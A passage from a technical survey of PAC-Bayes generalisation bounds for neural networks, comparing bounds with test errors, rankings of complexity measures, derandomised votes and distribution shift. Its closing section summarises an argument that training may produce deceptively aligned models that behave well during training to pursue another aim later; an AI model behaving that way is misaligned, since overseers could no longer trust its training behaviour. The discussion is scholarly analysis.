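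*Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers* (2026) sampled new problems at random, at 5 to 10 times the training size. The learned solvers succeeded on all 20 problems of each size and were 1.76 to 12.5 times faster than the best-tuned classical solver. On robust Kalman filtering, the learned solver needed more steps as the problems grew, while the classical solver did not. Because training did not use these larger problems, the bound for a fixed algorithm applies, and it has no divergence term. With 20 successes out of 20, the failure rate is at most 14% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is at most 1% would take about 300 successes in a row.

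## Do PAC-Bayes bounds track actual test error?

A bound can track test error in three ways. Its value can be close to the test error, it can rank networks in order of test error, and it can rise or fall with the test error when one thing changes, such as the sample size. A bound can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A bound that was always ten times the test error would rank every network correctly, but its value would be far off. A bound of 20% for every network with a test error between 15% and 19% would be close to the test error but couldn't rank those networks.

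### Are the values close?

The table lists the classification and language-model results reported so far that include both a bound and a test error. Except in Beck and Ochs and the language-model results, each prior is at the initial weights unless the table lists a different one.

| Source | Data and network | Test error | Bound | Bound ÷ test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Two-class MNIST, 600 units | 3.4% | 16.1% | 4.7 |
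| Dziugaite and Roy | Two-class MNIST, two layers of 1,200 | 3.5% | 22.3% | 6.4 |
| Dziugaite and Roy | Two-class MNIST, random labels | 50.3% | 135.2% | 2.7 |
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, differentially private prior | 12% | 21% | 1.8 |
| Dziugaite and Roy | The same, more accurate classifier | 6% | 65% | 11 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, fully connected | 9.2% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | The same, divergence given a tenth of its weight | 2.9% | 55.2% | 19 |
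| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 5.1% | 21.7% | 4.3 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, fully connected, prior from 50% of data | 2.0% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional, prior from 50% of data | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 9 layers, prior from 50% of data | 24.5% | 30.3% | 1.2 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | The same, another objective | 23.1% | 37.3% | 1.6 |
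| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior from 70% of data | 14.6% | 18.1% | 1.2 |
| Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues | MNIST, fully connected | 11.6% | 30.3% | 2.6 |
| Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues | The same, prior from 70% of data | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, prior from part of the data | 20% | 23% | 1.2 |
| Lyle and colleagues | ModelNet10, fully connected | 65% | 175% | 2.7 |
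| Lyle and colleagues | ModelNet10, partly invariant | 24.8% | 67% | 2.7 |
| Lyle and colleagues | ModelNet10, PointNet | 24.5% | 53.3% | 2.2 |
| Beck and Ochs | MNIST, rotations | 21.9% | 50.5% | 2.3 |
| Beck and Ochs | MNIST, rotations and translations | 24.8% | 53.7% | 2.2 |
| Beck and Ochs | CIFAR-10, rotations | 72.3% | 95.8% | 1.3 |
| Beck and Ochs | CIFAR-100, rotations and translations | 94.5% | 133.2% | 1.4 |
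| Beck and Ochs | ModelNet, rotations | 86.8% | 93.8% | 1.1 |
| Beck and Ochs | ModelNet, scalings | 42.4% | 52.5% | 1.2 |
| Beck and Ochs | Top tagging, Lorentz transformations | 41.9% | 59.1% | 1.4 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | GPT-2 small, compressed | 10.5 bits | 12.1 bits | 1.2 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | GPT-2 small, original | 4.35 bits | 70.8 bits | 16 |

With a prior trained on part of the data, the bounds are 1.2 to 1.6 times the test error. With a prior at the initial weights, the MNIST bounds are 2.6 to 19 times the test error. For learned optimisers, the error levels that Sambharya and Stellato guaranteed for 90% of problems were 1.4 to 2.9 times the measured levels.

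A low ratio means little when the test error is high. On CIFAR-100, Beck and Ochs's bound is vacuous but only 1.4 times the test error. With the same prior, the more accurate predictor often has the higher ratio, as in the first two rows for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

The PAC-Bayes part of the calculation also contributes little to the close values. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 published bounds that use trained priors with the simpler bound obtained by stopping after training the prior and testing its mean on the remaining data. The simpler bound was lower in 13 of the 14 cases. It was 1.2% for the convolutional MNIST network, compared with 1.6% from PAC-Bayes, and 9.4% for a dataset of spam emails, compared with 14.0%.

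The exception was the Electricity dataset, where the PAC-Bayes bound was 22.3% and the test-set bound was 22.9%. A Seeger-Maurer bound of 22.3% implies that the posterior's error on the examples used to compute the bound was at most about 21%. The prior's mean had a test error of 22.1%, so the extra training seems to have helped here.

### Do the bounds rank networks correctly?

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 complexity measures, some taken from bounds and others from experiments. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values of each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, optimiser, depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Repeated runs and a second dataset, of house numbers,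 brought the total to over 10,000. They trained all the networks towards the same low loss, because differences in training loss could otherwise help predict the generalisation gap.

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that it ranks correctly by generalisation gap minus the share it ranks wrongly. A perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0. But a measure can score well by tracking a single setting. One that depended only on a network's depth would score 0.362. They therefore also calculated Ψ, which compares networks that differ in only one setting and averages the scores over all seven settings. The depth measure's Ψ is only 0.11.

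The PAC-Bayes measures in this study are simpler than the bounds in the table above because they involve no search for a good posterior. The basic measure is essentially the norm of the weights divided by the largest level of random noise that can be added equally to all the weights while keeping the training error at or below 10%. The sharpness measures use the most damaging change of a given size instead of random noise. The scaled versions make the change to each weight proportional to the weight's size.

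| Measure | τ | Ψ | Score for depth | Score for width | Score for dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| Sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.816 | 0.185 | −0.359 |
| PAC-Bayes, scaled | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.896 | 0.195 | −0.215 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 | −0.086 | −0.076 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.270 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | −0.171 | 0 |
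| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.762 |
| True gap with added noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.360 | 0.657 |

The basic PAC-Bayes measure ranks about 65% of pairs correctly, and scaled sharpness about 74%. The last row shows the result of ranking the networks by their true gap with a random error of about two percentage points. Scaled sharpness does slightly better than this on Ψ. The spectral-norm bound, which multiplies the norms of the layers, ranks about 77% of pairs in the wrong order.

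Sharpness, the effect of the most damaging change to a network's weights, predicts which networks generalise best more accurately than the effect of random noise does, although the bound based on sharpness is always looser. A tighter bound is therefore not necessarily a better guide to how networks rank.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a measure can correlate with generalisation without explaining it. For example, a larger learning rate could change both how much noise a network tolerates and its generalisation gap, without either affecting the other.

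*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objects to averaging, because a theory that predicts well on average may fail completely in some situations. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues compared pairs of configurations that differed only in learning rate, width, depth, training set size or dataset (CIFAR-10 or house numbers). They trained each configuration ten times, giving 100 comparisons per pair, and discarded pairs whose generalisation gaps differed too little to distinguish from noise. A measure's robust score is its error rate on the pair where it does worst.

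They evaluated 24 measures on 1.6 million comparisons, and each measure was wrong on every comparison for at least one pair of configurations. This is a severe test, since one failure gives a measure the worst possible score, but the breakdown by setting is more informative:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some based on Frobenius norms failed for small networks.
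- For depth, most measures often failed. The scaled PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5.
- Width barely changed the generalisation gap, and only 328 of 4,000 pairs had a clear difference to predict. Every measure had a worst-case error near 100%, but some PAC-Bayes measures were right for a large share of the pairs.

*Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) also found that scaled PAC-Bayes measures correlated best with generalisation overall, and that measures based on Frobenius norms gave the least robust results.

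### Bounds that grow with more data

More training data usually lowers the test error, so a bound that tracks test error should fall too. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that bounds based on weight norms can rise instead. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes, with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training images had a score margin of at least 10. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to about 37% of its previous value, but the bounds became almost five times larger.

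One of these was the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, on which Behboodi and colleagues based theirs for equivariant networks. The formula divides by the square root of the sample size, but the product of the layers' spectral norms in the numerator grew roughly in proportion to the sample size itself. A bound based only on the number of parameters avoids this problem, though it is vacuous. The norm-based bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

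Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, which requires a single bound on the difference between true and empirical risk to hold for every predictor in a class. They prove that this approach can fail even when the class includes only the predictors that the training algorithm produces on typical samples.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal its class and D coordinates of random noise, whose squares add up to about 32. Training multiplies each input by +1 or −1, according to its class, and adds the result to the weights, so the weights contain a copy of every training input's noise.

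Suppose there are 100 training examples and 100,000 noise coordinates. We can measure each score so that a positive number means a correct answer:

- On a new input, the useful coordinates contribute 4. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, because it has almost nothing in common with the noise in the weights. The classifier is nearly always right.
- On a training input, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32, for a total of about 36.
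- If we reverse the sign of that input's noise, the total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier is wrong.

Reversing the noise in every training input produces a sample that the classifier gets entirely wrong. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so this sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform guarantee must hold for nearly all samples and all the classifiers trained on them, so it must hold for this classifier on the reversed sample. The classifier's empirical risk there is 100% and its true risk is close to zero, so the guarantee must allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points between them.

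Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network trained to tell which of two nearby spheres a point lay on. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified every point in the new sample, although its test error was low.

They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in these settings, even though such bounds limit the error in only one direction. This result applies to the original trained predictor. Removing the noise weights from the linear classifier produces a new classifier with very few parameters and a good bound. The result doesn't settle whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

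### The reply: bound a simpler predictor first

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the original predictor in such examples. They propose applying it to a simpler surrogate predictor, Q, and accounting for the difference separately. On average over samples, the generalisation gap of the trained predictor h is

[ R(h) − R(Q) ] + [ R(Q) − r(Q) ] + [ r(Q) − r(h) ]

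where R is the true risk and r the empirical risk. Uniform convergence only has to limit the middle bracket, which is the surrogate's own gap.

In the linear example above, the surrogate could be the classifier without its noise weights. Its gap is small because it has few parameters. Both classifiers fit the training data, so the last bracket is zero. A direct probability calculation shows that the noise in a new input rarely changes the answer, so the first bracket is small.

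Negrea and colleagues apply the approach to two other problems. The first is linear regression with more coordinates than training examples, where the trained predictor fits the noisy labels exactly. The surrogate is the predictor that the same method would have learned from labels without noise. The second is modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's problem, and discarding a few bits of information about the training sample gives a suitable surrogate.

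This means uniform convergence can still be part of an explanation, but it requires finding a surrogate and proving that the trained predictor is nearly as good. Negrea and colleagues do this only for these simple problems. For deep networks, a stochastic or compressed network is an obvious candidate. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that existing bounds for such networks may work because the noise or compression suppresses meaningless detail in the weights.

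### Changes in width, labels and symmetry

In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, wider networks had higher bounds but almost the same test error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, however, used trained priors and found that larger networks did not have larger divergences between posterior and prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger network learns a better prior from the first part of the data, so there is less to gain from moving the posterior away from it. The bound then moves in the same direction as test error because the prior already generalises better.

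Random labels raised Dziugaite and Roy's bound, as they should, but simpler PAC-Bayes measures do not always reflect such changes. Zhang and Louis applied the basic PAC-Bayes measure to a 50-layer network trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The measure was almost the same for all three datasets, although the network's test error differed clearly between them. Measures of this type also typically did not change when labels were corrupted.

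Measures based on weights can also change when the network's function does not. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can produce the same function at every step if the network's outputs do not depend on the scale of its weights. One schedule makes the weights, and any measure based on their size, grow enormously.

A PAC-Bayes bound that depends on functions instead of weights gave better results. Let p be the probability that a network drawn from the prior fits all the training labels. If the posterior is the prior restricted to those networks, its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/p). Each network fits exactly one labelling of the training inputs, so with two classes the average of p over all 2ⁿ labellings is 2⁻ⁿ. For typical random labels, the divergence is therefore about n ln 2 or more, and the bound on test error is at least about 50%. Real labels have a much larger p,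 so their bound is lower.

This bound rose steadily as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels. It also ranked the three datasets correctly and fell with sample size at about the right rate. The experiments used two-class versions of the datasets. Zhang and Louis estimated p with a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide network, so the bound cannot show how the optimiser or learned features affect test error.

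The bounds in earlier sections mostly moved in the right direction when symmetry changed, but the number of parameters or the architecture often changed too.

### What no bound of a given type can do

Some failures come from the form of a bound, so a more careful proof would not remove them. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) gives an example with a simple task, where inputs are points on a line and the label depends on which side of an unknown threshold they fall. A learner needs only on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε with probability 1 − δ, which is about 300 examples for ε = 1% and δ = 0.05. Livni and Moran prove that for any algorithm that learns this task, there is a realisable data distribution (one that some threshold classifies perfectly) that makes the PAC-Bayes bound arbitrarily large.

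For example, suppose the prior is uniform over thresholds between 0 and 1, and all the inputs lie in an interval of width 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ around the true threshold. The task is no harder than with spread-out inputs, because only the order of the points matters. But a posterior concentrated on that interval has a divergence from the prior of at least ln(10¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 2,300, which makes the bound on test error nearly 100% for 300 examples. A prior concentrated on the same interval would fix this, but it would fail if the true threshold were elsewhere.

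The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) records an objection that the paper's theorem uses a PAC-Bayes bound far from the tightest. Livni and Moran replied that even Seeger's tighter bound can fail. Training the prior on half the examples avoids the problem, because the other half can test the learned threshold directly.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) studies bounds meant to be close to the true risk for every algorithm and every data distribution. Its main theorem applies to a class of predictors with VC dimension d and a training sample of at most d/2 examples. In this setting, any estimate of the true risk calculated only from the class, the sample and the learned predictor is wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points for a large share of combinations of algorithm and distribution.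 This holds even if the distributions are realisable.

The argument for this figure is roughly as follows. The class can label some set of d points in every possible way, and the training sample contains at most half of them. Suppose the learned predictor fits the sample. Its true risk is zero if the true labels of the other points agree with its predictions, but at least about 25% if those labels are random. The sample and the predictor are the same in both cases, so the estimate is too, and it must be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

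Knowing the training algorithm can help in estimating true risk, but it doesn't always make an accurate estimate possible. If an algorithm always returns the same predictor, the task is easy because its training error is an unbiased estimate of its true risk. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain rich classes well enough, no estimate of its true risk can be accurate on every distribution. For parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen subset of bits contains an odd number of 1s, the unavoidable estimation error is 25 percentage points.

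Both of Gastpar and colleagues' results require a bound to be accurate for all distributions, including ones that don't resemble photographs or text. A bound can still be tight for a particular training method on a particular kind of data, and they conclude that researchers should state their assumptions about both. They count PAC-Bayes measures of flatness among the bounds that cannot be tight everywhere, but acknowledge that others may classify them differently. The main theorem does not cover held-out test sets because they use data that the algorithm has not seen.

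### Do the bounds explain generalisation?

Lotfi and colleagues argue that compression bounds can explain why networks generalise, because networks that fit real labels can be compressed much further than networks that fit random labels. This fits Wilson's view that generalisation depends on which solutions a method is biased towards.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that the PAC-Bayes part of this argument explains anything. They consider bounds that depend on the posterior only through its empirical risk and its divergence from the prior, such as the McAllester, Seeger-Maurer and Catoni bounds. They prove that the lowest value of any such bound over all posteriors depends only on how the training error is distributed among predictors drawn from the prior.

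For example, suppose a prior gives equal probability to two predictors with training errors of 0% and 50% on 500 examples. Catoni's early, simpler bound gives a limit of 6.2%. For a prior that puts all its probability on one predictor with a training error of 10%, the limit is 15.5%. The second prior has the lower average training error, but the first gives the better bound because it includes a predictor with no training error.

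A bound can therefore be better for real labels than for random ones only if the prior already gives more weight to networks that fit the real labels. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that a good PAC-Bayes bound shows that the prior is good, but not why. If the prior was trained on part of the data, the explanation would also have to cover that training.

They also calculate that, to guarantee an error rate of 1.5% on 60,000 examples with the early Catoni bound, the prior must give a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to predictors with a training error below 1.65%. They argue that this is demanding. Even if a prior sorted the MNIST images perfectly into 20 clusters, two per digit, and then labelled the clusters at random, it would label every cluster correctly with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰.

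This calculation depends heavily on the choice of bound, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that a tighter bound would require less of the prior. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ gives a divergence of 46. With no training errors, the Seeger-Maurer bound would then be 0.09%, well below the target, and even with 400 clusters it would be about 1.5%. The theorem about the prior still holds for this bound, but the prior can be much less informed than their figures suggest.

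Lotfi and colleagues do not train their prior on the data, so the objection to trained priors does not apply. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that the resulting bounds benefit from an insight into generalisation, but they credit compression rather than PAC-Bayes. A defender of compression bounds can largely agree, because under the theorem the explanation lies in the choice of prior, and a preference for short descriptions is a specific claim about which prior suits real data. The bound tests that claim quantitatively, as the experiments with shuffled pixels and labels show, but it does not explain why training finds networks with short descriptions.

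Zhang and Louis's objection concerns the compressed network's training error, which makes up much of the bound. In their tests, this error rose with the sample size until it was close to the compressed network's test error, while the divergence stayed almost constant. They conclude that the complexity term does not reflect how hard the data are to learn. However, the constant divergence is partly a result of their method, which fixes the number of adjustable values and so largely fixes the file's size. A file of fixed size also cannot memorise an ever larger sample, so the compressed network's training error should rise towards its test error.

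Their stronger point is that a bound on the compressed network does not explain the original network's accuracy. This matters less for the language models of Finzi and colleagues, because the bound there starts from the original model's training loss.

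## What does a valid bound leave open about the trained network?

Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, use medical diagnosis to explain why a bound for a stochastic predictor is often not enough. A stochastic predictor could give a patient two different diagnoses from the same scan, and a hospital needs the answer to be the same every time.

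Suppose a bound limits the stochastic predictor's true risk to 2%. Every network drawn from the posterior might have a risk of 2%, or 98% of them might be perfect and the other 2% always wrong. By Markov's inequality, at most 10% of the networks can have a risk of 20% or more. The claim in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (Bernstein, 2023) that PAC-Bayes bounds "say nothing about the generalisation of an individual function" is therefore slightly too strong. But the bound does not identify the bad networks, which could include the one people usually deploy, with the trained weights at the centre of the posterior.

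### Letting the networks vote

A majority vote gives each input the answer that has the highest total probability under the posterior, so its answers never vary. It can be wrong only on inputs where at least half of the posterior, by probability, is wrong. This gives

risk of the vote ≤ 2 × R(Q)

A limit of 2% for the stochastic predictor becomes 4% for the vote, and Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% becomes 32.2%.

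The factor of two does not account for whether the networks make the same mistakes. Bastian and colleagues also describe a second-order bound, which uses the joint error, the probability that two independently drawn networks are both wrong on the same input. On any input where the vote is wrong, two such networks are both wrong with probability at least one quarter, so the vote's risk is at most four times the joint error.

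Suppose that one fifth of the networks are wrong on each input, but a different fifth each time. The stochastic risk is 20% and the joint error is 4%, so the factor-two bound is 40% and the second-order bound is 16%, although the vote is never wrong. If instead all the networks fail on the same fifth of the inputs, the joint error is 20% and the second-order bound rises to 80%, while the factor-two bound stays at 40%.

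Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, start from an identity that holds for any single predictor h:

R(h) = (R(Q) − a) / (b − a)

Here a is the stochastic predictor's error rate on the inputs that h gets right, and b is its error rate on those that h gets wrong. The identity requires a and b to differ. For a majority vote, a is at least 0 and b is at least one half, so the worst case is the factor of two.

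Raising the lower limit on b improves the bound. If three classifiers have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the vote is wrong only when the first classifier is wrong, so b is at least 0.8 and the factor falls to 1.25. However, this vote just copies the first classifier. After training, Leblanc and Germain adjust the weights so that no group of classifiers has a total weight close to one half. The table compares the results with those of the older bounds, and each method trains its own vote.

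| Dataset | Factor two: bound | Factor two: test error | Second-order: bound | Second-order: test error | New method: bound | New method: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 46.9% | 22.2% | 52.9% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 21.7% |
| Cod-RNA (non-coding RNA) | 40.2% | 12.0% | 47.4% | 11.7% | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| Haberman (survival after surgery) | 75.2% | 26.5% | 110.5% | 26.1% | 37.8% | 26.5% |

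The new bounds are much closer to the test errors, but on Cod-RNA the test error almost doubled. Leblanc and Germain acknowledge that tightening the bound sometimes reduces accuracy. Some of these votes are also barely useful as classifiers. About 26% of the patients in the Haberman data died within five years, so always predicting survival would do as well as the new method.

A vote among neural networks takes a lot of computation because each prediction requires running many of them. Bernstein looks for a single network, called a Bayes point machine, that approximates the vote. The thesis shows that the networks that fit a training set concentrate on such a network as their width and normalised margin both go to infinity. This result is a reason to prefer wide networks with large margins, but because it concerns the limit, it does not give a numerical risk bound for a network of finite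 width.

### A guarantee for one random draw

Another approach is to draw one network from the posterior and keep it. Bastian and colleagues call a bound for this network "disintegrated". In the version that they take from Rivasplata and colleagues, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h:

kl(r(h)||R(h)) ≤ [ ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

The only change from the Seeger-Maurer bound is that ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for the drawn network replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of that logarithm over Q. In the proof, averaging exp(n · kl(r(h)||R(h))) · P(h)/Q(h) over Q gives at most the average of exp(n · kl(r(h)||R(h))) over the prior, and the mean of that over samples is at most 2√n. Applying Markov's inequality to the sample and the draw together then gives the bound.

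The guarantee is narrower than the original because it covers only the posterior that a fixed algorithm produces, not all posteriors. It also covers only one draw from that posterior, so it doesn't hold for a network found by drawing repeatedly until the training error is low. To choose among ten draws, a user can apply the bound to each with δ/10, which adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the numerator.

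*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) replaces the logarithm with a Rényi divergence, which depends on the whole posterior and not on the particular draw. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the version it uses is twice the KL divergence. The Rényi divergence is much easier to minimise than the logarithm: in one MNIST experiment, training with the logarithm gave a bound of 25%, and training with the Rényi divergence gave 1.1%.

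Their best results came from priors trained on half of the data. In one setting, a convolutional network had a test error of 0.77% and a bound of 1.31% on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 10.35% and 10.73%. The divergences were about 0.001 or less, so these bounds too were essentially held-out tests.

Viallard and colleagues report that the single-draw bound was tighter than a bound for the stochastic network, which was 3.63% in the same MNIST setting. Most of the difference comes from estimating the stochastic network's training error from only 400 draws. With the 150,000 draws that Dziugaite and Roy used, the difference would almost disappear.

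Bastian and colleagues apply the single-draw bound to voting by drawing one set of voting weights and certifying the resulting vote directly, without the factor of two. They split the sample in two if the voters must also be trained on it, and use each part to set the weights for voters trained on the other. The certificate then covers a weighted average of the two votes' risks. If an equally weighted average is 5%, one vote could still have a risk of 10%.

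A single-draw bound for a neural network still does not cover the trained weights, because the drawn network has random noise added to those weights. Compression bounds cover one fixed network, but it is the compressed network rather than the trained one. The margin argument for equivariant networks covers the trained network, but its bounds are generally vacuous.

### A claimed bound for unmodified ImageNet networks

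Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, claim a useful bound for unmodified trained networks. Their method divides the possible inputs into regions, chosen without using the training set or the network, and counts the training images in each. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on the number of images, the number of regions and how evenly the images are spread across the regions. The method has no prior, posterior or divergence, so it is not PAC-Bayesian.

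Than and Phan applied the bound to 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with 200 regions and a stated confidence of 95%. They formed the regions around random points in pixel space, around random points in another network's feature space, or by clustering the validation images. The table shows three of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Training error | Test error | Bound, pixel regions | Bound, feature regions | Bound, clustered regions |
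|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 V1 | 26 million | 13.1% | 23.9% | 49.8% | 45.1% | 39.6% |
| ConvNext Large | 198 million | 3.8% | 15.6% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 30.3% |
| ViT L 16 V1 | 304 million | 3.5% | 20.3% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 30.0% |

All the bounds are above the measured test errors and far below 100%. For given regions, the bound adds the same amount to every network's training error, either 36.7, 32.0 or 26.5 percentage points, so it ranks networks by training error alone. A few rows of the published table differ, apparently because their entries are in the wrong order. The bound is slightly lower for ViT L 16 V1 than for ConvNext Large, although ViT L 16 V1 has a test error almost five points higher.

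A constant margin also casts doubt on the theorem. A lookup table that stores the label of every training image and misclassifies every other image has zero training error and a true risk close to 100%, but the formula would limit that risk to 26.5%. Than and Phan state that the model may depend on the training set, so the theorem can't hold as stated for every such model. In their proof sketch, they first treat the model as fixed and then average over models, a step that normally requires the model to be independent of the sample. Unless some further condition excludes memorisation, the figures in the table are not guarantees.

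Than and Phan also report a correlation of 0.986 between test error and a measure of how the network's errors line up with the data. This is weak evidence of predictive power, because they calculated it for only six networks and the measure is itself a weighted sum of error rates on the validation images.

### Failures on rare kinds of input

As with learned optimisers, a low average risk can hide complete failure on a rare kind of input. With a 2% bound on the error rate, the network could be wrong about every scan from an old machine that supplies 2% of the data. It could instead have an error rate as high as 20% on a kind of input that makes up a tenth of the data. Than and Phan found that the errors of ImageNet networks do tend to concentrate in particular regions of the input space.

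A user who knows in advance which kinds of input matter can compute a separate bound for each kind, using only the training examples of that kind. Leblanc and Germain prove a theorem of this type for the inputs that a fixed predictor gets right and those it gets wrong. Each bound is looser because the divergence stays the same while the number of examples falls. For instance, a kind that makes up 2% of 60,000 training examples has 1,200 examples. If the network makes no errors on them and the divergence is 5,000, the Seeger-Maurer bound on the error rate for that kind is 98.5%. With a divergence of 30, which a well-trained prior can achieve, the bound is about 3%.

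Sample size also limits how small the bound can be. With 60,000 examples, no training errors, zero divergence and δ = 0.05, the Seeger-Maurer bound on the error rate is still 0.015%, so it can't rule out complete failure on a kind of input that occurs less often than about once in 6,500 cases. A network that handles a million cases a day could receive such inputs up to about 150 times a day.

### When the distribution changes

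When the data distribution changes, the rise in a predictor's risk is limited in the same way as the rise in a learned optimiser's failure rate. If no combination of input and label becomes more than C times as likely as before, the new risk is at most C times the old one. With C = 10, a 2% bound on the old risk becomes a 20% bound on the new one. Once C reaches 50, the new bound is at least 100% and gives no information about the new risk.

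C is infinite if the new data include anything that had zero probability before. A hospital might buy a scanner with a different resolution, or doctors might change the definition of a disease, so that familiar scans get new labels. The bound then doesn't limit the error on the new cases. The network's answers on all the new inputs could change from right to wrong without affecting its training error or its true risk on the old distribution. An exact symmetry can extend the bound to some of the new cases, but only if the labels share that symmetry.

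### Learned invariance that fails on unfamiliar images

Lyle and colleagues tested whether networks trained by data augmentation learn to ignore rotation in general. They trained fully connected networks on either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing, rotating the images by multiples of 90 degrees. During training, they measured how much each network's outputs varied across the four rotations of a test image, first on the dataset it was trained on and then on the other one.

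The outputs varied little on new images from the training distribution, as they would if the networks had learned the invariance. But as the MNIST network became steadier on rotated digits, it became less steady on rotated clothing. Learning the general rule that rotation does not matter would have made it steadier on both, so it had apparently learned something that gave steady answers only for digits.

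In this experiment, Lyle and colleagues measured the variance of the outputs, which can rise simply because the outputs grow during training. They did not compute a PAC-Bayes bound for these networks, but such a bound would not have revealed the problem because it would have depended only on digits. Clothing images have practically zero probability under the MNIST distribution, so no useful C connects the two distributions.

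Among networks with the same architecture and training data, the results also differed much more between random seeds on the unfamiliar dataset than on the familiar images, where the networks behaved alike.

### Which algorithm did training find?

Networks that agree on the training distribution can compute different functions. Suppose every square in a set of images is red and every circle is blue. A network that sorts the images by shape and one that sorts them by colour both have zero risk, but they disagree about a blue square. Their empirical risks are also equal, since they give the same answer on every training image.

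The divergence can differ, but only because of the prior. Suppose a code fixed in advance describes the colour rule in 1,000 bits and the shape rule in 1,100. With 60,000 examples and no training errors, the Seeger-Maurer limit is 1.16% for colour and 1.28% for shape. Both limits are valid, whichever rule training found. The colour limit is lower because the colour rule had a higher prior probability, so it is not evidence that the network uses colour or that colour would predict new images better.

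*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* questions whether a short code shows that the network has learned a simple rule. Any preference fixed in advance would give the same guarantee, so the theorems do not depend on a special definition of simplicity. For example, one could pick a program a million bits long before seeing the data and assign it the one-bit code "0". If the program then fitted the data, its bound would be excellent, although nobody would call it simple. Fortuin (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, similarly argues that simplicity has no practical universal definition, because it is always relative to a prior or a system of representation.

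Wilson argues that generalisation depends on which solutions a method favours, which is a claim about why the risk is low. It can be true whether the network in the example learned shape or colour, since the method could favour either rule.

Some arguments about simplicity in AI alignment concern what a network computes internally. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argues that training leads by default to deceptive models, which behave well during training to pursue a different aim later. Part of his argument is that many different aims would give a model a reason to behave well during training, so a process that favours simple models could produce one with a simple aim of its own.

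Critics reply that deep learning adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching over programs or circuits of different lengths, so conclusions about the shortest program may not carry over. Even people who accept some simplicity bias disagree about whether it is reassuring, and some place their hopes instead in the ways that real networks depart from a pure preference for simplicity.

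A PAC-Bayes bound can't settle this dispute. If a deceptive model and an honest one give the same answers throughout the training distribution, they have the same empirical risk and the same true risk. Any difference between their bounds comes from the prior, which need not favour the models that gradient descent tends to find. To tell the models apart, we would need inputs on which they disagree, or direct evidence about their internal computation.
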